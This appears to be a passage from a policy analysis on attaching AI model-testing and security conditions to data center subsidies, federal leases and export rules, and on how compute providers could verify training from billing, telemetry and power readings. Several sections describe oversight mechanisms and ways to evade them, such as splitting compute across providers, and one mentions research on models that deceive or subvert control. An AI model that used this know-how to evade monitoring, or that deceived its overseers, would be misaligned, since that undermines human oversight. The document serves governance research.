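That could still have been worth a great deal. At the average rate of CoreWeave's first two Ellendale leases, a 1-gigawatt data center would bring its landlord about $156 million of rent a month. Opening six months sooner, and so collecting rent sooner, might matter far more to a developer than the $10 million a year that Constellation could save on its loan for Crane.

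Section 4(h) of the order listed ten kinds of terms for the leases or related contracts, and three of them concerned AI models:

- **Security:** Companies had to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These would protect buildings and equipment, and also the weights of any model that someone developed, acquired, changed, used or stored at the site.
- **Evaluation:** The company that owned or operated the data center had to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studied the risks of advanced AI. The agreement would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site, to assess risks to national security and other significant risks.
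- **Government use:** Owners and operators had to take part in recurring assessments of what the models meant for national security. Where procurement law allowed, they also had to offer the government access to the models on terms no worse than market rates.

These duties depended on where a model was trained or run, not on who owned it. They would have covered a model that Cedar trained in Texas and only ran at a federal site. A model that Cedar trained at the federal site and then moved to Texas would still have counted as developed at the site. The terms also extended to models developed or changed "in the course of work performed on the site", which could include copies kept elsewhere.

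But the company that signed might have had no control over the model. The order defined the private parties as those that had a contract with one of the two departments, and it let one company own a data center and another operate it. It also allowed for training by "third-party partners". If Birch had operated the site and Cedar had rented chips there, Birch would have signed the evaluation agreement, but it could not have handed over Cedar's model for testing unless its contract with Cedar allowed that.

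The order didn't explicitly require a flow-down clause to fill this gap, but an operator would have needed one to meet its own obligations and could have asked for it before it had any customers at the site. The departments could also have asked labs to sign as partners, since applicants had to describe the training they expected at the site and propose security measures. While several developers were competing for the land, the departments could have favored one whose lab had already agreed to be tested.

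The evaluation term was a fairly weak control on releases, because agreeing to facilitate evaluations doesn't oblige a lab to wait for the results, fix a problem or hold back a dangerous model. Biden also told the departments to require the terms only as far as their legal authority and the public interest allowed, which gave them room to soften or omit some.

The order set no specific penalty for refusing an evaluation. A department could presumably have made the duty a condition of the lease and ended the lease over a breach, but evicting a data center that cost tens of billions of dollars would have been an extreme response to a dispute over testing. Biden asked for regulations with "appropriate penalties" to protect computing hardware at defense sites, and told the Energy Department to impose similar requirements where the law allowed.

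### How the federal terms disappeared

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order kept the offer of federal land and directed agencies to speed up permits. It also directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large projects through measures that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. A data center could qualify if it used more than 100 megawatts or if its sponsor committed at least $500 million.

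None of this support came with a duty to evaluate models or protect their weights. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, had suggested that AI infrastructure might be common ground between the two administrations. That was partly right, because Trump kept the land program but dropped the conditions.

The revoking order doesn't mention any lease signed under Biden's program, and public accounts don't confirm one. The departments had until June 30 to announce the winners and work out how the winners could apply for leases, so a department that kept to the schedule would have had only about three weeks to sign one before the revocation.

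A signed lease might have kept the terms in effect, because a president can't ordinarily rewrite a private company's contract by revoking the order that led to it. The government could still have chosen not to enforce the terms. A duty in a federal lease therefore depends on each later administration's willingness to enforce it, unless Congress makes enforcement mandatory.

At the Energy Department's site in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy will be OpenAI's landlord, the 2025 order would have required SB Energy to sign an agreement about evaluating OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own contract would have been with SB Energy, but the department could have asked OpenAI to sign the agreement too before offering the land. Executive Order 14318 doesn't forbid such a term in an individual lease, but it doesn't instruct the department to seek one.

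### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department had already tried to reach the users of rented computers through regulation. In January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure over the internet, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required these companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers.

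The duty would also have extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services, which would have had to verify their own customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Otherwise a customer could have hidden behind a reseller, just as a lab can behind a neocloud in a subsidy agreement.

Cloud companies would have had a year to set up their identification programs, according to Mondaq (2024). They would also have had to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The commerce secretary could have exempted some companies and restricted or barred certain foreign customers.

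Under the proposal, the government would have learned who was training a model, but the customer would not have had to test it. The proposal also didn't apply to American labs, so a neocloud that rented chips to OpenAI would have had nothing to report about the lab.

Cloud companies objected to the proposal's details. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) argued that its definition of covered services lacked a "coherent and rational scope" and that the department hadn't explained what an adequate identification program would involve. The complaint about scope would also be serious for a subsidy condition, because a company can't pass a duty on to its customers if it can't tell which ones the duty covers.

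The rule apparently never took effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The department may not have formally withdrawn it, but a proposed rule does not bind cloud companies.

### The 2026 rule on remote access to chips

For years, Chinese companies barred from buying advanced American chips could rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

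The Bureau of Industry and Security largely closed that route on November 19, 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center supplying a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

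The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Together they would need roughly one megawatt of power, less than 1 percent of the capacity CoreWeave rents in Building 4 at Ellendale.

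An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites, because the rule adds together data centers that share computing resources. But a customer might be able to rent smaller amounts from several unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at each.

The duty still applies after the chips are sold. If an overseas data center later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase, so a neocloud abroad can't escape the export rule by buying its chips from someone else. In Virginia, by contrast, a landlord can't bind a company that refuses to sign the certificate.

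Operators and chip exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners. Deliberate ignorance is a poor defense, because US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Operators may also need to learn what a customer is doing, since the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. How well an operator could check whether the exemption applies is a technical question.

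Data centers already supplying these companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". In guidance the previous May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the export rules that they didn't have to stop ongoing use, so some may have signed contracts they now need a license to honor. Violations of US export law can also bring civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, a loss of export privileges and, for willful violations, prison.

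It is too early to judge the results. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and the first deadline for existing services falls a month later.

The rule is stronger than subsidy conditions in that it applies without anyone's agreement and stays with the equipment. But it relies on the federal government's power over exports. The bureau's stated concern is foreign data centers, and a chip that an American company buys and uses in Abilene isn't an export. The rule also depends on a customer's nationality and doesn't govern how the customer tests or releases a model. The same document formally rescinded an earlier export control on model weights, which was part of a January 2025 rule that the government had never enforced.

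### Export permission with conditions attached

Some export rules work more like a subsidy, because a company applies for something valuable and accepts conditions in return. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and meet requirements for identifying customers and preventing improper remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

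The exporter agrees to safeguards that concern later users of the chips, because it can't make the sale without a license. A company has much less reason to accept such conditions in exchange for a one-percent discount on a loan.

Countries outside the United States can also use permission to operate a data center as leverage. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* (2026), an opinion piece, presents Singapore's licensing of AI data centers as a template for computing permits. Such a license would ordinarily bind the operator, so it could reach a lab only if the operator had to put matching terms in its customers' contracts. The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for companies based in the United States. An operator in Singapore may therefore have to satisfy both the Singaporean and U.S. governments.

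### A certificate that would reach a lab

A state could adapt Virginia's certificate by making a neocloud's exemption depend on its largest customers' signatures as well as its own. Birch would then have $100 million at stake on its $2 billion of chips and would ask Cedar to sign before renting them out. If Cedar later broke the duty, the state could claim the money from Birch, so Birch would want a contract term making Cedar cover the loss.

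The state would also need someone to judge whether Cedar had kept its promise. Virginia's agency can count jobs from payroll records, but it has no such record of how a lab tests a model. Biden's order gave that work to the AI Safety Institute. A state could accept a report from a federal body or from an independent evaluator it had approved in advance.

The hardest term to settle might be how long the duty lasts. If the state could reclaim the $100 million at any time over ten years, Birch's lenders would worry that Birch could owe the money because of another company's behavior. If the risk ended after three years, as it typically does in Virginia, Cedar could ignore the duty from the fourth year without costing Birch anything. The state could instead reduce the amount at risk each year, but keep some of it at risk for as long as Cedar used the chips.

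| Instrument | Who has to comply | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's certificate | The landlord and each tenant that signs | Joining the sales-tax exemption | The state agency and tax department | Each company repays its own savings if the group misses a target | In use; no confirmed repayment by a tenant |
| Leases under Executive Order 14141 | The data center's owner or operator | Developing, changing, running or storing a model at a federal site | The AI Safety Institute evaluates models; federal standards cover security | None specified for refusing an evaluation; regulations were to set penalties for hardware security | Trump revoked the order after six months; no confirmed lease |
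| 2024 customer-identification proposal | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Serving a foreign customer; an extra report if it trains a large model | The cloud company or reseller, which reports to the Commerce Department | The department could restrict or bar certain customers | Apparently never took effect |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Chip exporters and data center owners or operators | Supplying computing power above the threshold to companies from China and other listed places | Exporters and operators investigate customers; the Commerce Department reviews licenses | Export restrictions, fines and possibly prison | In force; too early to judge |

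## What a compute provider can check and enforce: technical studies

A state that wanted to take back Birch's exemption because Cedar had broken a promise would need evidence. Birch could supply some, because Cedar's models run on Birch's machines. In March 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers do this kind of work, and researchers have since tested how much a provider can learn without reading its customers' code or data.

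### The four roles

Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a compute provider protects buildings, machines and networks to make a model's weights hard to steal. Providers already employ guards, restrict access and update the software built into their hardware. The paper judged such measures good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against expert, government-backed hackers. The lab also has to protect its own accounts and train its own staff.

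A record keeper logs who used which chips and for how long. If a model later caused harm, investigators could use these records to find out who trained it.

A verifier checks what customers report. If Cedar told the government that it had trained several small models and no large one, Birch could compare that statement with Cedar's chip use.

A compute provider acting as an enforcer refuses or withdraws service. For example, it could decline to start a very large training run until the lab showed that it had notified the government. Providers can already suspend a customer's account. They generally can't block one particular model, because they would have to inspect the customer's code or data to recognize it.

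The proposal built on an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, but gave the government no technical means of checking the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found the same weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and also relies on companies' own reports.

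### What billing records show

To send a bill, a cloud company has to know who the customer is, which machines it rented and for how many hours. The provider can use the same information to estimate how much computing the customer could have done:

- Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. At 34 percent of that speed, 40,000 of them would perform about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, just over the 2023 order's threshold. Heim and colleagues gave a rougher figure of 60,000 chips for the same speed and period. The 40,000 chips would need about 53 megawatts, roughly a third of the capacity CoreWeave rents in Building 4 at Ellendale.

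This total is an upper limit for any one job. Cedar could have used the chips for one large training run, several small ones or answering users' requests. To help establish how chips were used, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data center operators keep a registry of workloads and account for their chip-hours. If reliable records showed that 95 percent of Cedar's computing went to answering users' requests, at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations could have gone into training, a twentieth of the threshold.

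Billing records identify the account holder, who may be a reseller rather than the end user. They also cover only one provider, as Ansari points out, and leave out any computers the customer owns.

### Telling training from other work

A compute provider can look for signs of training in power use, network traffic and the activity of each chip, because training involves work that inference, or running a finished model, does not. During training, after the model produces an output, the computer works backward through the model to calculate how its weights should change, then updates them. In a large training run, thousands of chips also exchange results in regular patterns.

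When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from classifiers that sorted AI workloads on a research cluster with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that real data centers run more varied jobs, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports better results than earlier work. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across nine chip models, its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, catching 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other jobs. The largest machines in the test had eight chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

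A 3 percent false-alarm rate can still make many of the classifier's flags wrong when training is rare. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training runs, the classifier would catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 other jobs, so more than a third of its flags would be mistakes. The provider could reduce the number of false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues also suggested asking those customers to declare what they are running and following up when the readings don't match.

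The readings are only as trustworthy as the company that collects them. Birch can monitor Cedar this way if Birch controls the software that manages the machines, but some customers rent "bare metal" servers and run all the software themselves. When a lab owns its data center, as Google does, a regulator would depend on readings from the lab's own systems.

A sensor outside a chip can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload, and could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. An inspector using this method would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuing presence at the site. *Verifying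 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements, also from an H200, to study whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared.

Measurements of a whole site's power supply may even be enough to detect training. Chips in a large training run draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that takes about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a site whose operator did not try to hide this cycle. Its method detected at least 96 percent of large training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so that rate would produce about three false alarms daily at a site with no large training run. Combining a full day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

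These numbers are useful because, as Ansari noted in April, no published study had given a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. But they come from simulated data, and the researchers had not checked their model of inference against measurements from real sites. The method also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight, could trigger a false alarm.

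### What requires access to code or data

A provider can't currently tell what data a customer trained a model on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Providers promise not to look at customers' code or data without permission, except to maintain the system or comply with the law.

Better sensors wouldn't solve this. During a typical safety test, a model answers questions, so the chips do much the same work as when it answers users. Birch might be able to show that Cedar ran a model for ten hours before releasing it, but not whether the questions were about biological weapons or cooking.

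Confidential computing might eventually provide the missing evidence. Some chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. Cedar and a regulator could agree on a test, which Cedar could then run on its model inside the protected area. The hardware would sign a statement that this test had run on this model and produced a certain score. The regulator could check the signature without seeing the weights.

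The regulator would also want to know whether the lab had released the same model it tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues receipts for inference, which could show that the model serving users had passed the required evaluation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar checks that would keep models and data private.

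None of these techniques is ready to support a subsidy condition that starts next year. Heim and colleagues said that developers had yet to prove them in everyday use. Ansari cites an estimate that a related technology, on-chip meters that count a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Until then, a government that wants to know about safety tests needs the lab to show its results to an evaluator.

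### How visibility falls along the chain

Many companies that receive public support know very little about how anyone uses the computers. Constellation, for example, can't even measure the electricity use of a particular Microsoft data center.

A local utility can measure a site's total electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that this total limits how much computing could have been done, because every operation takes some energy. DTE could therefore help check a report of total computing at the Saline Township site. It would need a meter that takes at least two readings a second to look for the rhythm of training, but utilities typically bill large customers from readings many minutes apart.

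A landlord can usually measure the power going to each rack or data hall and log who enters the building. It could also confirm that a site has guards, cameras and locked equipment. At Ellendale, Applied Digital could do all of this without knowing which labs use CoreWeave's chips over the internet.

A neocloud has customer accounts, records of chip-hours and often readings from the hardware. It could use these to verify a customer's identity, check a lab's report of how much computing it used, and tell a regulator when a safety test was due. For example, if a state required tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the neocloud Birch could report that the lab Cedar had probably passed that amount, and the regulator could ask Cedar for the test results.

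| Company | What it can observe | Condition it could help verify | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Electricity use of the whole site | A rough limit on total computing | Who uses the chips and for what |
| Landlord | Power to racks or halls; entry to the building | Physical security | Remote users and their jobs |
| Neocloud | Accounts, chip-hours, network traffic and often chip readings | Customer identity; compute reports | Training data and the content of safety tests |
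| Lab | Code, training data, weights and test results | Model evaluations, if an outsider can check them | Little about its own models |

A shorter chain can make verification harder. With Anthropic Direct, no cloud company has its own record of how Anthropic uses the chips, so a government would have to rely on the landlord's power readings, Anthropic's reports or inspectors.

### Objections to using providers as regulators

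A lab might reasonably object that its chip use is a trade secret even if nobody reads its code, because a sudden increase could reveal that a new model is coming. The provider may also be a competitor, as SpaceX is when it rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX already knows how much capacity it has rented out, but a duty to classify Anthropic's jobs would require it to study a rival's work more closely.

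*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues replied that their proposal covers only the few companies that use enough computing power for frontier AI, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. They also suggested that providers contact the government only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

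That reply is convincing for a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, but weaker for inference, which involves huge numbers of small requests, many from individuals. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly notes that to track large amounts of inference, the provider would need to learn something about its purpose.

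Another objection is that a provider won't report or cut off a customer it can't afford to lose. CoreWeave, for example, gets most of its revenue from one company. Heim and colleagues were especially worried about collusion where a lab and its provider are partners or the same firm. They recommended outside inspections, whistleblower schemes, licenses for providers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

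Those measures would probably work better for reporting than for enforcement. CoreWeave's auditors and lenders also rely on its billing records, so falsifying them would be risky. A provider that must report by law can also tell its customer that it had no choice. It would be much harder for a provider to cut off a customer that pays it billions of dollars, so a government that wanted this done reliably would need to order the cutoff rather than leave the decision to the provider. If the lab owns the data center, there may be no outside customer's bill to check.

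Labs can spread their work over several providers, and often do for ordinary commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues argued that this is a limited problem if the computing threshold is set slightly above what the largest existing models use. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much computing, so a lab would need more than ten large providers to keep each one's share below the threshold.

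In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers identify their customers and report large jobs to a central body. That body would add up related jobs and flag high totals for inspection. They expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, which would make the reporting manageable. They concede that the method could fail if separate parts of a training run needed to exchange almost no data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that detection will be difficult unless providers share information.

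The threshold would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally capable one would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later and would fall below a fixed threshold.

A state could require reports from the data centers it subsidizes, but it would learn only about the computing done there. Anthropic uses capacity from several suppliers in different states, so none of those states could work out the total computing used for a model from its own reports. A federal reporting law could cover all the American sites.

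## How labs respond to costs and conditions at rented sites

Even if a state could check whether a lab had kept its promises, the lab might rent elsewhere to avoid making them. No government appears to have enforced a subsidy condition about how a lab tests or releases its models. Executive Order 14141 came closest, but President Trump revoked it before any confirmed lease. The best available evidence is therefore what a lab would gain or lose by agreeing to such a condition, and how labs have responded when governments and the public asked them to accept other costs.

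### How a landlord can pay for a lab's promise

Suppose Cedar AI rents a building directly from Alder Properties, and a state offers Alder $100 million if Cedar lets outsiders test its models. The tests would cost Cedar $5 million. If Alder offers to cut the rent by $20 million in exchange for Cedar's agreement, Cedar would end up $15 million better off and Alder $80 million better off. Any cut between $5 million and $100 million would benefit both. Cedar may therefore accept the state's condition even though the state pays only Alder.

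Now suppose the condition governs every model Cedar makes and costs it $500 million. Even if Alder gave Cedar the entire $100 million subsidy, Cedar would still lose $400 million, so it would rent elsewhere. Alder could also turn down the subsidy to keep its tenant. Either way, the state would get no promise about AI models.

The cost of a condition depends heavily on whether it delays a release. Six evaluators working for four months at $500,000 a year each would cost about $1 million. But if a new model would earn Cedar $250 million a month, delaying it by two months would cost $500 million. So a lab might let evaluators in but refuse to wait for their results.

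### Fixed leases, scarce power and many sites

The bargain is easiest before the companies sign a lease. If Cedar already has a ten-year lease, it can refuse the condition and keep the building at the same rent. Alder could pay Cedar to change the lease, but Cedar would know that Alder loses $100 million without Cedar's consent and might demand most of that money. If Cedar rented through Birch Cloud instead of directly from Alder, Birch would have to agree too, and its lenders might object.

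Scarce power makes it more expensive for a lab to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. If such capacity were worth 20 percent more to a lab than its price, the lab would lose $250 million for each month it went without it. Waiting two months for another site would cost as much as the $500 million condition.

But Alder could still decline the subsidy, and Cedar could then stay without promising anything. Scarcity helps the government mainly when the government controls something the project needs, such as land, a permit or a grid connection. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, representing $156 billion of potential investment. A refused permit can cost a lab far more than a lost tax break, though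 the law limits what a city may demand in return for a permit.

Labs with many sites can also move work between them. OpenAI, for example, passed up the expansion at Abilene, a site it already used. If a condition covered only models trained in the subsidized building, a lab could train elsewhere and use that building to answer users' requests. The landlord would then keep the subsidy without the lab changing how it tests its models.

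A condition on all of a lab's models closes that loophole, but a state acting alone has to offer enough to cover the whole cost of complying. Once a lab has accepted the duty at one site, accepting it at another adds little cost, so offers from several states can add up. Six states offering $100 million each for the same promise could together exceed a $500 million cost. A large enough federal subsidy alone could also cover the cost.

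### The tax credit that OpenAI wanted

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked for a federal subsidy that would easily have been large enough. Its letter to the White House science office (Lehane, 2025) proposed extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to AI servers, AI data centers and grid equipment. The credit covers 35 percent of qualifying costs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If the full $25.5 billion cost of Microsoft's expansion at Abilene qualified, the credit would be about $8.9 billion, nearly 18 times the cost of the expensive condition in the example.

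The data center's owner, which often isn't OpenAI, would normally claim such a credit. Congress doesn't appear to have extended the credit to data centers. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the build-out.

Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a "backstop" could lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow more against the same assets. She answered "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. For example, if a federal guarantee persuaded a bank to lend 85 percent of the price of $10 billion of chips instead of 70 percent, investors would need to put in $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion.

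Friar withdrew the word "backstop" the same day, saying it had "muddied the point". The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. But Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was still asking for subsidies that could help its suppliers and the companies that build data centers.

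Critics of these requests mostly wanted financial protections. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked what support the administration planned to give AI companies and how it would ensure taxpayers shared the benefits. She didn't ask about model safety. Bloomberg's commentary *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argued that Congress should tie any support to "clear and measurable public benefit requirements".

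OpenAI offered no promise about its models in return for the tax credit, but Lehane proposed a trade involving safety tests. He suggested that companies that voluntarily worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that replaced the AI Safety Institute, should get liability protections, such as preemption of state laws on frontier model safety. OpenAI was thus willing to discuss testing in exchange for a legal benefit that would apply to the whole company, regardless of its landlord.

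### Promises to pay for power

Labs have been more willing to make promises about electricity. In *Covering electricity price increases*, published in February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. It also said it would bring new power online, or else estimate and cover the price increases its demand causes for consumers. This could be expensive, since the grid upgrades for the Saline Township site alone will cost $500 million.

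Anthropic made this commitment for data centers that partners develop for its own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices, so it made no firm promise about sites like SpaceX's Colossus 1.

*Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the White House was already discussing a similar agreement with large technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed that agreement, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), on March 4. They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power they need and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also agreed to pay for power that utilities bring online for them, whether or not they use it.

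In July the administration expanded the pledge to cover "the full chain of parties" whose decisions affect a family's electricity bill (EPA, 2026). Utilities, developers and 23 governors joined. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page now lists CoreWeave and Applied Digital, the tenant and landlord at Ellendale, as well as Crusoe, SB Energy and DTE.

Anthropic and its partners Fluidstack and TeraWulf are not on that list, but the pledge may still affect them. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) told companies that hadn't signed to expect regulators to use the pledge as a benchmark when dividing up grid costs.

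Since each company signs for itself, the pledge doesn't depend on flow-down clauses. But it is voluntary, although Trump had earlier called it "mandatory", according to Inside Climate News. It includes no penalty, and the governors promised to follow it only "to the greatest extent possible". Nick Zenkin, an analyst quoted in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*, said federal energy regulators have no authority to enforce it. State commissions could write its terms into their tariffs, but the pledge doesn't require them to.

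The government offered no tax break, loan or permit in return for signing the pledge. The companies may have wanted protection from opponents of data centers. Klaus and MacCarthy think the signatories hoped to make it politically safe for officials to keep supporting AI. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Sacks called the pledge a much better approach than the ban on new data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. The risk of losing sites may have influenced the labs more than any subsidy did.

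Klaus and MacCarthy argue that states now have to turn the pledge into enforceable rules. Virginia's regulators started before the pledge existed, creating a rate class in November 2025 for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. These customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years and pay at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60 percent of their generation costs, even if they use less power than they contracted for.

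Pennsylvania may go further, as Governor Josh Shapiro wants the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers to depend on certification under new standards, which cover the cost of new power plants and environmental concerns. The state expects the exemption to cost more than $517 million a year by fiscal year 2030–31. A company would have good reason to comply if certification cost it less than the sales tax it saved. If legislators agree, the condition would apply to data center sites but would not cover model testing.

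### Outside evaluators without a subsidy

In September 2026 the leaders of frontier labs called for pacing AI development. As a first step, companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given such access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

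OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are temporary and limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether its models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Apollo may tell the public what restrictions it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

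Neither lab accepted evaluators in return for support for a data center. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", though he added that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. Federal pressure has since become more explicit. The White House's SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

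These programs examine much more of a lab's work than a landlord or neocloud could observe, but they don't necessarily change what the lab releases. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. A lab can also let a four-month pilot end without breaking any promise.

### Bills that would regulate developers directly

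Hashim and colleagues report that three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block the release of dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for a model's unintended actions against others |
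| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer would need approval before each release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of these proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could still attach conditions to subsidies. The duties would fall on the developer, whoever owned the building. The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before a company used them internally. A condition tied to one site would be hard to apply to that internal use if the lab did it at another site.

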